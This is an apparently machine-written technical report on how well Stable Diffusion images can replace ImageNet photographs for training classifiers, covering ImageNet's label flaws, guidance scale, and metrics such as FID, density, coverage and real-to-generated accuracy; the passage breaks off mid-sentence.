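# Stable Diffusion images as substitutes for real ImageNet photographs

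## ImageNet classes, Stable Diffusion and what substitution means

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that computer-vision researchers use to train and compare image classifiers, programs that name what a picture shows. Its best-known subset, ImageNet-1K, has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, including dog breeds, mushrooms and kinds of boat. Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion can also produce labelled images. A researcher enters a class name as the prompt and uses the same name to label the resulting image. This report examines how well such images can replace the photographs.

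In *Fake it till you make it* (2022), Sariyildiz, Alahari and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate a counterpart of ImageNet-1K, matching the number of images in each class, and trained a ResNet-50 (a standard 50-layer image network) on it from scratch. Its top-1 accuracy on real photographs, meaning how often its first choice was the right label, was 42.9%, compared with 76.1% for a ResNet-50 trained on the same number of real photographs. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would score 0.1%, so the generated images clearly carry much of the information that separates the classes, but the lower accuracy means they clearly lack some of what real photographs provide.

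### The photographs and their classes

ImageNet's classes come from WordNet, a lexical database of English that groups words with the same meaning into synonym sets, or synsets, and gives each set a short definition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers of an annual recognition contest chose 1,000 synsets such that none is an ancestor of another in the WordNet hierarchy. In 2012 the organisers replaced 90 categories with dog breeds to make the task more fine-grained, which is why 120 of the 1,000 classes are dog breeds.

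ImageNet's builders searched for candidate photographs by entering each synset's synonyms into several image search engines. They also added words from the parent synset ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into languages including Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then saw each candidate beside the synset's definition and voted on whether the object was there. The instructions encouraged them to accept pictures regardless of clutter, partial views or the number of objects. Harder classes needed more votes, with perhaps five for a picture of a Burmese cat but only a few for a picture of a cat.

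The dataset has 1,281,167 training photographs (732 to 1,300 per class), 50,000 validation photographs (50 per class) and 100,000 test photographs. The organisers keep the test labels private, so researchers normally report accuracy on the validation set, and "ImageNet accuracy" nearly always means validation accuracy.

Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test photographs by hand and found five wrong labels. They checked only whether the labelled object was present, which could not catch classes whose definitions overlap or have drifted. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) looked for such classes in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*. WordNet defines "tiger cat" as a cat with a striped coat, but the class also contains ocelot-like wild cats and many tigers. When they ran OpenCLIP, a model that matches images to text, on the training photographs of this class, it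 labelled 23.8% of them "tiger" and only 6.9% "tiger cat". "Laptop" and "notebook" are separate classes for what is now the same object. The training photographs of "canoe" mostly show canoes, with some kayaks, while the validation photographs all show kayaks. Of the 50 validation photographs of "planetarium", 34 show one building in Buenos Aires.

These oddities matter for substitution because generated images have to match them too. A generator that produced only flawless striped house cats for the prompt "tiger cat" would fit the dictionary definition but miss roughly a quarter of the ImageNet class.

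Training on all 1,000 classes takes a lot of compute, so many experiments use ImageNet-100, a random subset of 100 classes with 126,689 training photographs. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 200 random classes with 500 photographs each. Accuracy is higher on these subsets because a classifier has fewer wrong answers to choose from. With real training photographs, Sariyildiz and colleagues got 87.4% on ImageNet-100, compared with the 76.1% above. Scores should therefore be compared only when they come from the same set of classes.

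### How Stable Diffusion makes an image

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images. Latent diffusion models do this on a compressed version of the image, because working on millions of pixel values is slow and uses much of the computation on detail that people barely notice.

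An autoencoder handles the compression. Its encoder turns an image $x$ into a smaller grid of numbers $z$, called the latent, and its decoder turns a latent back into an image. In version 1 of Stable Diffusion, the grid is eight times smaller than the image along each side and has four numbers per cell. A 512 by 512 image with three colour values per pixel (786,432 numbers) becomes a 64 by 64 by 4 latent (16,384 numbers). The compression loses a little fine detail, which CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* lists among the model's limitations.

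Training the denoiser then goes as follows. Take the latent $z_0$ of a training image, draw random noise $\epsilon$, and mix the two:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The step number $t$ sets the proportions. At small $t$ the latent is almost clean, and at the largest $t$ almost nothing but noise remains. A neural network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy latent, the step number and an encoding $c$ of the image's caption, and has to predict the noise. Training lowers the squared error

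$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\rVert^2$$

averaged over images, noise draws and steps. To make a new image, the procedure runs the other way: it starts from pure random noise, removes a portion of the predicted noise, repeats this (50 steps is the usual setting), and passes the final latent through the decoder. A different starting noise gives a different image for the same prompt, and so one class name can yield any number of pictures.

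Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to give matching images and captions similar numerical codes. The encoder turns a prompt into a series of vectors, one for each word or piece of a word. Inside the denoiser, cross-attention lets each region of the latent draw on the vectors most relevant to it. The developers kept the text encoder fixed while training the denoiser.

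The training images came from the web. *LAION-5B* (2022) presents a dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs, 2.32 billion of them in English. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) explains that the makers took image addresses and alt text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and used CLIP to score how well each text matched its image. Nobody checked the pairs by hand. According to CompVis, version 1.1 was trained on the English pairs and then on 170 million high-resolution images. Version 1.2 continued from version 1.1 on a subset that an automatic estimator had scored above 5 for aesthetic quality, and version 1.4 continued from version 1.2 on another subset chosen for aesthetics.

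So the two collections are biased in different ways before anyone writes a prompt. ImageNet's annotators accepted cluttered and half-hidden objects, while the last rounds of Stable Diffusion's training favoured good-looking pictures. The labels differ too, since web page authors write the alt text and need not follow WordNet's definitions.

### The guidance scale

One setting has an outsized effect on the images. Ho and Salimans (2022) proposed it in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training, the caption goes missing at random (for 10% of images in Stable Diffusion 1.4), so that the same network learns to predict noise both with and without a prompt. At generation time the sampler computes both predictions and combines them:

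$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing) + w\,[\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing)\,]$$

Here $\varnothing$ stands for the empty prompt and $w$ is the guidance scale. The bracket is the direction in which the prompt pushes the prediction. With $w = 0$ the prompt has no effect, and with $w = 1$ the formula reduces to the ordinary prediction for that prompt. At $w = 2$ the sampler goes twice as far in the prompt's direction, and at 7.5, the usual default, seven and a half times as far. (Ho and Salimans write the formula so that their $w$ is one less than this one, a frequent source of confusion between papers.)

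What this does to the range of images is easiest to see in an idealised form. If the network's predictions were exact, guidance would amount to sampling, at each noise level, from a reweighted distribution:

$$\tilde p(z_t \mid c) \;\propto\; p(z_t \mid c)\; p(c \mid z_t)^{\,w-1}$$

The last factor is the probability that an image belongs to the class, raised to a power. For example, two pictures may be equally likely for the prompt "whippet", but one shows the dog clearly and has a class probability of 0.9, while the other has a probability of 0.5 because a sofa hides half the dog. At $w = 1$ they keep equal weight. At $w = 2$ the clear picture gets 1.8 times as much weight, and at $w = 7.5$ about 46 times as much. Real networks follow this only approximately, but guidance still favours the clearer images. In a toy example with three classes, Ho and Salimans showed that each class moved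 away from its neighbours and shrank into a smaller region as guidance increased. Sariyildiz and colleagues saw the same effect with ImageNet prompts, where a scale of 2 gave visibly more varied images than 7.5, with slightly lower visual quality.

### Two distributions and two ways to miss

The class distribution $p(x \mid y)$ describes which real photographs $x$ carry the ImageNet label $y$ and how often each kind occurs. The distribution $q(x \mid t_y)$ describes the images that the generator produces from $t_y$, the prompt written for that label. Perfect substitution would mean $q(x \mid t_y) = p(x \mid y)$ for all 1,000 labels. Because $q$ depends on the whole generation recipe, changing the prompt or the guidance scale changes it even when the generator stays the same.

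The generator fails on fidelity when it produces images that would never, or almost never, occur under $p$. These include dogs with five legs and realistic pictures of the wrong thing. The ImageNet class "papillon" is a breed of toy spaniel, but given only the class name, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced butterflies, because *papillon* is French for butterfly. For "pirate ship", its images tended towards cartoons.

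The generated distribution can also fail to cover parts of $p$, which is a failure of diversity. Every image may be a good example of its class while the set leaves out most of the ways the class appears in photographs. Sariyildiz and colleagues noticed that their generated objects tended to be large and centred in the frame, while the ImageNet photographs had more varied settings and often several objects of the class. Increasing guidance usually improves fidelity but reduces diversity. Inspecting images one at a time will not reveal this loss. Scores such as FID, density and coverage compare the generated and real sets as a whole.

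Generating more images does not cure a mismatch, and the reason is visible in the theory that Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Real-Fake*, start from. For a classifier $f$ from a family $\mathcal{F}$, trained on a set $S$ drawn from the same distribution as the test images, the following holds with probability above $1-\delta$:

$$\text{test error} - \text{training error} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal{F}| + \log(1/\delta)}{|S|}}$$

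The right-hand side shrinks as the training set grows, but the guarantee only covers test images from the distribution that supplied $S$. If $S$ comes from $q$ and the test photographs come from $p$, unlimited generated images make the classifier reliable on generated images but do not remove any error caused by the difference between $q$ and $p$.

### Replacing, adding and testing

Generated images can be used for ImageNet in several ways, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another. In *Leaving Reality to Imagination*, Bansal and Grover (2023) tried all of them with Stable Diffusion 1.5, generating 1.3 million training images and 50,000 test images from 80 caption templates like "a photo of a dog".

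| Use of generated images | Classifier trained on | Classifier tested on |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | Photographs | Photographs |
| Replace the training photographs | Generated images | Photographs |
| Add to the training photographs | Photographs and generated images | Photographs |
| Replace the test photographs | Photographs | Generated images |

Replacing the photographs is the most demanding use of generated images in training, because the classifier never sees anything that $q$ leaves out. When generated images only supplement the photographs, the photographs already cover $p$, and the generated images help if they add something new, even something rare in ImageNet such as sketches. In a generated test set, a mislabeled image counts against a classifier that identifies it correctly, and a set of only easy images makes a mediocre classifier look good.

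Much of the evidence rests on the cross-accuracies in two of the rows. Let $f_q$ be a classifier trained only on generated images and $f_p$ one trained on photographs.

$$\text{generated-to-real} = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim p}\,[f_q(x) = y]$$

$$\text{real-to-generated} = \Pr_{x\sim q(\cdot\mid t_y)}\,[f_p(x) = y]$$

In the second formula, $y$ runs over the classes in equal or ImageNet-like proportions. Shmelkov, Schmid and Alahari (2018) called the two accuracies GAN-train and GAN-test in *How good is my GAN?*, after generative adversarial networks, the leading image generators of the time. Ravuri and Vinyals (2019) named generated-to-real accuracy the *Classification Accuracy Score*, and newer papers often write Synth→Real and Real→Synth. To interpret either number, readers need the same network's photograph-to-photograph accuracy, which is 76.1% in the ResNet-50 example.

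Generated-to-real accuracy falls when the generated images lack diversity, look unrealistic or carry the wrong labels, so a low score alone does not show which problem caused it. A high score does not prove that the generated images match real ones either. Ravuri and Vinyals point out that a generator that had memorised the training photographs would score as well as the photographs themselves. So could one that mixed real-looking images with pure noise, as long as the noise looked nothing like any photograph and did not change the classifier's decisions on photographs.

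Real-to-generated accuracy mostly reflects fidelity, not diversity. Shmelkov and colleagues note that a generator repeating one memorised training image would do very well on it. When real-to-generated accuracy is far above generated-to-real accuracy, Adamkiewicz and colleagues take this as a sign that the generated classes form well-separated clusters, which a classifier trained on photographs can sort easily, with few of the borderline cases that real photographs contain.

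## Measuring the distance between generated and real images

Measuring generated-to-real accuracy requires training a new classifier for each set of images. In 2019 Ravuri and Vinyals estimated that one ImageNet measurement took about ten hours of cloud computing and cost about 15 dollars, not counting the generation of the 1.3 million images. People who build or tune generators want a faster answer, so they usually compare a sample of generated images directly with a sample of photographs and report one or two numbers. These numbers are useful for judging whether generated images can replace photographs only if the numbers track how much a classifier can learn from the generated images.

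### From pixels to features

Nearly all the scores start by passing each image through a network that has already learned to recognise things, and keep the numbers from one of its last layers, called the image's features. Comparing pixels directly would be misleading, because moving a photograph one pixel to the left can change its pixel values a great deal while the picture looks the same, as Naeem, Oh and colleagues point out in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020).

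Scores that compare generated and real images usually rely on Inception-v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, to turn each image into a list of 2,048 features. Images with similar content tend to get similar lists. Each list is a point in a 2,048-dimensional space, so each set of images forms a cloud of points. The scores differ in how they compare the two clouds.

### Fréchet Inception Distance

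The most widely used score is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues introduced in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017). It describes each cloud by its centre and its spread:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ are the average feature vectors of the real and generated images, and $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ are their 2,048 × 2,048 covariance matrices. The diagonal of each covariance matrix holds the variance of every feature, and the other entries show how pairs of features vary together. $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal of a matrix. Lower values mean closer sets, and 0 means that the two sets have the same mean and covariance.

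With a single feature, the FID reduces to $(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2+(\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. If the feature has mean 10 and standard deviation 3 for the photographs, and mean 11 and standard deviation 1 for the generated images, the FID is $1 + 4 = 5$.

The formula gives the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between two Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, which is the smallest average squared distance points must move to turn one distribution into the other. *A Stochastic Analysis Perspective on Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that FID therefore compares Gaussian approximations of the features, not the image distributions themselves.

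Real photographs do not get an FID of 0 either. Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Fault in Our Metrics*, compared random subsets of the ImageNet training photographs with the full training set. The FID was 4.13 for a subset of 10,000 photographs, 1.37 for 30,000 and 0.85 for 50,000. These differences come from sample size alone. The reference photographs and image resolution also affect the FID, so values from different papers are comparable only when the set-ups match.

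### What FID misses

FID cannot detect differences that leave the mean and covariance of the image features unchanged. This matters because the features do not follow a Gaussian distribution, as *Evaluating generative networks using Gaussian mixtures of image features* (2021) found. *FLD+* (2024) gives a simple example in which the distance between a single Gaussian and a mixture of four Gaussians is 0 because they have the same overall mean and covariance.

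Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, started with 512 images of random noise and adjusted their pixels until their Inception mean and covariance approached those of an ImageNet reference set. The results still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, better than the 58.6 for 512 held-out photographs. Both values are high because the samples are so small. The noise images had an unfair advantage because Chen had fitted them to the reference set itself, but a useful score should still rank photographs above noise.

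The choice of network also matters, because Inception learned to separate ImageNet classes and may discard visual information irrelevant to that task. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, compared 17 scores with people's judgements of realism. They found that FID did not reflect how realistic people judged images from diffusion models, the class that includes Stable Diffusion. They recommend features from DINOv2, a network that learned from images without labels. This fixes only part of the problem, because a Fréchet distance on DINOv2 features still uses only means and covariances.

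The third weakness is that FID combines fidelity and diversity into one number. In the single-feature example, generated images with a standard deviation of 5 would also get an FID of 5, although their spread is too wide and the first set's was too narrow. Chen tested this on real Inception features by moving every point towards or away from the average. Shrinking the spread by 20% gave nearly the same FID as stretching it by 10%. Shrinking it by 10% gave 19.43, slightly better than the 19.50 for the unaltered photographs. A small loss of diversity can therefore leave FID almost unchanged or even improve it.

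Several newer scores address some of these problems. The Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which *A Study on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (2022) describes, drops the Gaussian assumption and needs fewer images than FID. It compares how similar images are within each set with how similar they are across the two sets. However, it is still a single number that doesn't show in which direction the sets differ. Chen's proposed score, ZID, combines six statistics and checks them against the values that arise when the labels "real" and "generated" are shuffled at random. It also reports separately whether the generated set is too narrow or too spread out. When Chen varied the guidance scale of DiT-XL/2, a diffusion model trained on ImageNet classes, this separate result changed from too spread out at low guidance to too narrow at high guidance.

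### Precision and recall

Another approach reports fidelity and diversity as two scores. In the common version, which Kynkäänniemi and colleagues proposed in 2019, every real image $x_i$ gets a ball in feature space. The radius $r_k(x_i)$ is the distance from $x_i$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other real images, so balls are small where photographs are plentiful and large where they are rare. Each generated image $y_j$ gets a ball in the same way, with a radius that depends on the other generated images. With $N$ real and $M$ generated images,

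$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\Big[y_j \in \bigcup_i B(x_i, r_k(x_i))\Big]$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[x_i \in \bigcup_j B(y_j, r_k(y_j))\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Precision measures fidelity as the share of generated images that fall inside at least one ball around a real image. Recall measures diversity as the share of real images that fall inside at least one ball around a generated image.

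Naeem and colleagues found three faults in precision and recall. When they drew both sets from the same 64-dimensional Gaussian, precision was 0.68 and recall 0.67, although a perfect match should score near 1. Outliers distort both scores, because an isolated point has a very large ball. Adding poor, atypical images to the output of StyleGAN, an image generator, raised recall by more than 11% on one dataset and 15% on another. Recall also responded slowly to lost variety. In a test with ten clusters, they steadily increased the share of generated points in one cluster, and recall barely changed until that share reached 90%.

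### Density and coverage

Naeem and colleagues proposed two replacements that use only the balls around the real images:

$$\text{density} = \frac{1}{kM}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[y_j \in B(x_i, r_k(x_i))\big]$$

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{some } y_j \in B(x_i, r_k(x_i))\big]$$

Precision counts a generated image if it falls inside the ball of at least one real image. Density counts how many of these balls contain each generated image, averages the counts and divides by $k$. A generated image therefore adds more to density when it lies among many real images than when it lies near an outlier. Coverage is the share of real images whose ball contains at least one generated image.

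Four real points on a line, at 0, 1, 3 and 7, illustrate how the scores behave. With $k = 1$, their nearest neighbours lie at distances 1, 1, 2 and 4, so the balls are the intervals $[-1,1]$, $[0,2]$, $[1,5]$ and $[3,11]$.

Suppose a generator produces the points 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Each lies in the first two intervals and in neither of the others, so the total count is 6. Dividing by $kM = 3$ gives a density of 2. Two of the four intervals contain a generated point, so coverage is 0.5.

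A second generator produces the points 0.5, 4 and 9. The point 0.5 lies in two intervals, 4 lies in $[1,5]$ and $[3,11]$, and 9 lies only in $[3,11]$. The density is $5/3$, and coverage is 1 because every interval contains a generated point. The table also gives precision and recall, and includes a third generator whose last point is far from the real ones.

| Generated points | Precision | Recall | Density | Coverage |
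|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.5, 4, 9 | 1 | 1 | 5/3 | 1 |
| 0.4, 0.5, 20 | 2/3 | 0.75 | 4/3 | 0.5 |

The stray point at 20 is 19.5 away from its nearest generated neighbour. Its ball runs from 0.5 to 39.5 and includes the real points 1, 3 and 7, so this one image raises recall from 0 to 0.75, while coverage stays at 0.5. Density can also be misleading. In the first row, the generator with the least variety has the highest density because all its points lie where two real balls overlap. A density above 1 means that generated images are concentrated where real images are densest, not that they are more realistic than photographs.

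Naeem and colleagues also worked out what a perfect generator would score. Its expected density is 1. For coverage, imagine pooling the real and generated images and looking at the neighbours of one photograph. The photograph stays uncovered only if its $k$ nearest neighbours in the pool are all real. If the two sets are large and equal in size, each neighbour is real or generated with even odds, so this happens with probability $1/2^k$, and

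$$\mathbb{E}[\text{coverage}] \approx 1 - \frac{1}{2^k}$$

With $k=5$ and 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images, the setting Naeem and colleagues recommend, a perfect generator has an expected coverage of 0.969. With half as many generated images as real ones, its expected coverage falls to $1-(2/3)^5$, or about 0.87. Interpreting a coverage score therefore requires knowing both sample sizes and $k$.

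### Doubts about the balls, and a newer alternative

These repairs also have problems. *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) reports that density becomes unreliable as the number of samples grows. Unusual photographs can still inflate density because the balls around them are large, so *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) limits the radii.

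Vashist and colleagues argue against using the balls at all, because they enclose too much empty space. In one of their examples, the real and generated points form two clearly different pentagons, but precision, recall and coverage are all 1, density is 2.5 and the Fréchet distance is 0.

They also encoded 5,000 images from LAION-5B with Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, added noise to the latents and decoded them again. At the highest noise level the damage was visible, but precision and recall were still within 0.01 of 1, coverage was 0.99 and density had fallen only from 1.21 to 1.18. With so few images in so large a space, a photograph's third-nearest neighbour is far away, so a damaged copy still falls inside the ball that reaches to that neighbour.

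Their third complaint is that the scores depend on $k$. For one generator, coverage was 0.50 at $k=1$, 0.88 at $k=3$ and 0.97 at $k=5$. These are almost exactly the ceilings that Naeem and colleagues derived (0.5, 0.875 and 0.969), so the theory predicts this change with $k$. The more serious problem is that coverage cannot distinguish this generator from a perfect one when using Inception features and 10,000 images on each side.

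In place of the balls, Vashist and colleagues propose a version of the Chamfer distance, which uses the distances themselves:

$$\text{Chamfer-Fidelity} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\min_i \lVert y_j-x_i\rVert$$

$$\text{Chamfer-Coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_j \lVert x_i-y_j\rVert$$

Lower scores are better for both fidelity and coverage. In the example on the line, the clustered generator scores 0.43 for fidelity and 2.4 for coverage, while the spread-out generator scores 1.17 and 1.0. The two scores thus show that the clustered generator has better fidelity but worse coverage. In the noise test, both scores rose steadily as the damage increased.

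Vashist and colleagues then applied the scores to generators trained on ImageNet. StyleGAN-XL and DiT-XL/2 have almost the same FID (2.09 and 1.92), but they differ clearly in Chamfer-Fidelity (76.17 and 58.00) and Chamfer-Coverage (62.56 and 53.91), both computed on DINOv2 features. These results concern image quality and leave open whether the Chamfer scores would also predict how well a classifier learns from the images.

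### Recognisability and diversity

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now*, designed two scores with training in mind. For each recipe (a generator, a guidance scale and a way of writing prompts), they generated 50 images per ImageNet class. They then classified all 50,000 images with a ViT-B that has 86.2% accuracy on ImageNet photographs.

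Their recognisability score is the average over classes of the F1 score, which combines two error rates. For the class "whippet", let $P$ be the share of images the classifier calls whippets that came from the whippet prompt, and let $R$ be the share of images from the whippet prompt that it calls whippets. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

This is close to real-to-generated accuracy, which would depend only on $R$. The F1 score also falls when images generated for other breeds look like whippets.

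Their diversity score is the standard deviation of the images' features within a class, averaged over all classes, with features from the same classifier. Unlike coverage, it doesn't use photographs. A class full of unrelated pictures would score very high, so the diversity score means little without recognisability. For example, when a language model turned each class name into many different sentences to use as prompts, Stable Diffusion at a guidance scale of 2 produced images with a diversity of 0.850 but a recognisability of only 0.315. Prompts built from captions of ImageNet photographs gave 0.757 and 0.573, and a classifier trained on the resulting images was more accurate on real photographs (55.04% against 38.42%).

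### Do the scores predict training value?

Ravuri and Vinyals argued in 2019 that FID does not predict how well a classifier will learn. Their main evidence came from comparing two generators trained on ImageNet. One was BigGAN-deep, a generative adversarial network, and the other was VQ-VAE-2, which compresses images into a grid of codes and learns to produce new grids. *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification* (Azizi, Kornblith and colleagues, 2023) lists published FIDs at 256 by 256 pixels of 6.9 for BigGAN-deep and 31.11 for VQ-VAE-2. By this measure, BigGAN-deep's images are much closer to photographs. Yet a ResNet-50 trained on them reached 42.65% accuracy on real photographs, against 54.83% for one trained on VQ-VAE-2's images.

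The comparison is slightly unfair, because the FID of 6.9 comes from a different sampling setting than the classifier's training images. Ravuri and Vinyals also measured the FID of those training images, and the order is the same in their results table. Truncation is BigGAN-deep's counterpart to guidance. The sampler redraws any random input outside a chosen range, and a narrower range gives cleaner images that look more alike.

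| Training images | FID | Top-1 accuracy on photographs |
|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 0.2 | 20.75 | 5.11% |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 0.6 | 12.41 | 25.51% |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 1.0 | 7.42 | 39.07% |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 1.5 | 11.78 | 42.65% |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 2.0 | 28.67 | 40.98% |
| VQ-VAE-2 | 38.05 | 54.83% |
| Photographs passed through VQ-VAE-2 | 8.69 | 69.90% |
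| Photographs | 2.47 | 73.09% |

Azizi and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They varied the sampling settings of a single generator, a version of Google's Imagen that they had fine-tuned on ImageNet, and found that FID and generated-to-real accuracy were highly correlated. A guidance scale of 1.25 was best on both measures for the part of the model that makes the initial small image.

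Both findings can hold because the two comparisons vary different things. Increasing one generator's guidance mainly reduces the variety of its images. The covariance of the features shrinks, which raises FID, and the classifier trains on fewer kinds of each object, which lowers its accuracy. The generator's other peculiarities stay roughly constant, so they don't disrupt the relation between FID and accuracy.

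Those peculiarities differ between generators, and FID does not weigh them as a classifier does. The clearest evidence is the row for ImageNet training photographs that Ravuri and Vinyals compressed and decompressed with VQ-VAE-2, which left them looking nearly identical to the originals. FID rose from 2.47 to 8.69, worse than BigGAN-deep at its best, but training on these images lowered accuracy by only about three points. So FID penalizes VQ-VAE-2's images for slight traces of compression that hardly affect a classifier, while BigGAN-deep's lack of variety does serious harm in training.

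FID also ignores labels. It pools the images of all 1,000 classes, so swapping the labels of dogs and boats would ruin a classifier trained on the images but leave FID unchanged. This problem occurs in practice when Stable Diffusion generates butterflies for the label "papillon", which only adds a few extra butterflies to the pool. Computing FID separately for each class would help in principle, but Ravuri and Vinyals warn that it is unreliable with so few images per class.

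Even within one generator, FID and accuracy agree over only part of the truncation range. They improve together from truncation 0.2 to 1.0, with a correlation of magnitude 0.98 across the six settings Ravuri and Vinyals tested there. Beyond 1.0, FID almost quadruples while accuracy stays within four points, and the magnitude of the correlation over all eight settings is only 0.16. Azizi and colleagues tried guidance scales of up to 5 for generating the small image and 30 for enlarging it, so many of their settings probably lay in the range where the two measures agree because guidance was already removing useful variety.

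Fan and colleagues provide a check on this explanation because they varied both the generator and its settings. Across their 54 recipes, FID and accuracy were only moderately correlated. With Stable Diffusion and caption prompts, raising the guidance scale from 1.5 to 10 worsened FID from 2.40 to 3.72 and cut accuracy from 54.66% to 33.59%. Imagen without fine-tuning, at a guidance scale of 1.5, had a worse FID (4.55) than any of those Stable Diffusion settings but still gave a better classifier, with 61.51% accuracy. Within Imagen, raising the scale from 1 to 1.5 worsened FID but improved accuracy.

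Scores that measure fidelity and diversity separately are more informative about training, as long as nobody assumes that higher is better for both. Adamkiewicz and colleagues found that accuracy on photographs tended to rise as coverage rose and density fell. This fits the example on the line, where the narrowest generator had the highest density. FID can help rule out the worst guidance scales for a single generator with little compute, but choosing between generators still requires training a classifier on the images of each.

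## Classifiers trained on photographs, tested on generated images

FID, coverage and similar scores compare whole sets of images, so they do not show whether a picture generated for "whippet" contains a whippet. A classifier trained on ImageNet photographs can check this directly. Measuring this real-to-generated accuracy requires no new training and gives a separate result for each class.

Interpreting that result is harder. If the classifier answers "greyhound" to an image generated for "whippet", it may have misjudged a good picture of a whippet, or the generator may have drawn a greyhound. Let $v$ be the share of generated images that show their class as ImageNet uses the label, $a$ the classifier's accuracy on those images, and $b$ the share of the remaining images to which it gives the intended label anyway. Then

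$$\text{real-to-generated accuracy} = v\,a + (1-v)\,b$$

An accuracy of 72% can mean that every image is correct and the classifier recognises 72% of them. It can also mean that a fifth of the images are wrong and the classifier recognises 90% of the rest ($0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$, assuming it never assigns the intended class to a wrong image). Whether researchers attribute a low score to the generator or the classifier depends on which of the two they trust.

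### A test of the generator

*Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion* (Stöckl, 2022) examines which objects the generator can draw. Stöckl used Stable Diffusion 1.4, at its default guidance scale of 7.5, to make ten images for each of 26,204 WordNet synsets for objects, including 861 ImageNet classes. A ViT-H/14 classifier with 88.55% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet photographs then labelled the 8,610 images of these classes. On average, it labelled 4.16 of the ten images per class correctly. It recognised at least one image for 73% of the classes and all ten for 14%.

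Results varied widely by type of object. The 11 building classes averaged 7.18 out of 10 and the 61 vehicle classes 4.95. The 376 animal classes averaged only 2.72, which implies about 5.3 for all other classes. The classifier recognised no images for 162 of the animal classes. Animal labels are unusually specific, and Stöckl found that recognition fell slightly for classes deeper in the WordNet hierarchy. A picture that would pass for a ferret counts as wrong if the label is "black-footed ferret". Broad classes are much easier. On the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures, classifiers trained on photographs recognised up to 96.86% of the images from recent generators in *GenSyn10* (2026).

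Stöckl's prompts probably also lowered the scores. They were WordNet definitions without the class name, so the prompt for "dog" was a sentence about a member of the genus Canis. Stable Diffusion's training captions come from the web, where few people caption a picture of a dog that way. *Diversity and Diffusion* (Marwood, Baluja and Alon, 2023) used the synset names instead, with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the same guidance scale. Its classifier recognised 68.5% of the images, although it was weaker on photographs than Stöckl's (80.8%). The studies differ in other ways too, but the 27-point gap on generated images suggests that a good part of Stöckl's result is due to the prompts rather than to what the generator can draw.

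### Why images miss their class

Some wrong images come from words with more than one meaning. In ImageNet, a "papillon" is a dog and a "drake" is a duck. Stable Diffusion drew butterflies for the first, and Marwood and colleagues got images of the musician Drake for the second. A prompt that lists two names for the same chameleon can also produce a picture with several animals. Adding WordNet's parent term or definition to the class name, as Sariyildiz and colleagues did, fixes the most obvious of these mistakes.

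In other cases the generated images match the class name, but ImageNet's photographs show only a narrow range of what the name covers. Its photographs for "whiskey jug" show clay jars with distinctive labels, so a classifier trained on ImageNet will often fail to recognize correctly generated images of other whiskey jugs.

To measure the effect of ambiguity, Marwood and colleagues generated 50 images per class, ran their classifier on them and manually inspected the 300 classes with the lowest accuracy. They reworded the prompts of the 105 classes in which ambiguity alone explained the errors. Accuracy over all 1,000 classes rose from 68.5% to 72.2%. Since the other 895 classes kept their old images, the reworded classes must have gained about 35 points on average.

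Differences in style and composition are less simple. The cartoon-like images for "pirate ship" still show pirate ships, so a failure to recognise them is partly the classifier's. The large, centred objects that Sariyildiz and colleagues noticed probably make the images easier to classify than photographs. Marwood and colleagues' results fit this, since accuracy fell as they made the images more varied:

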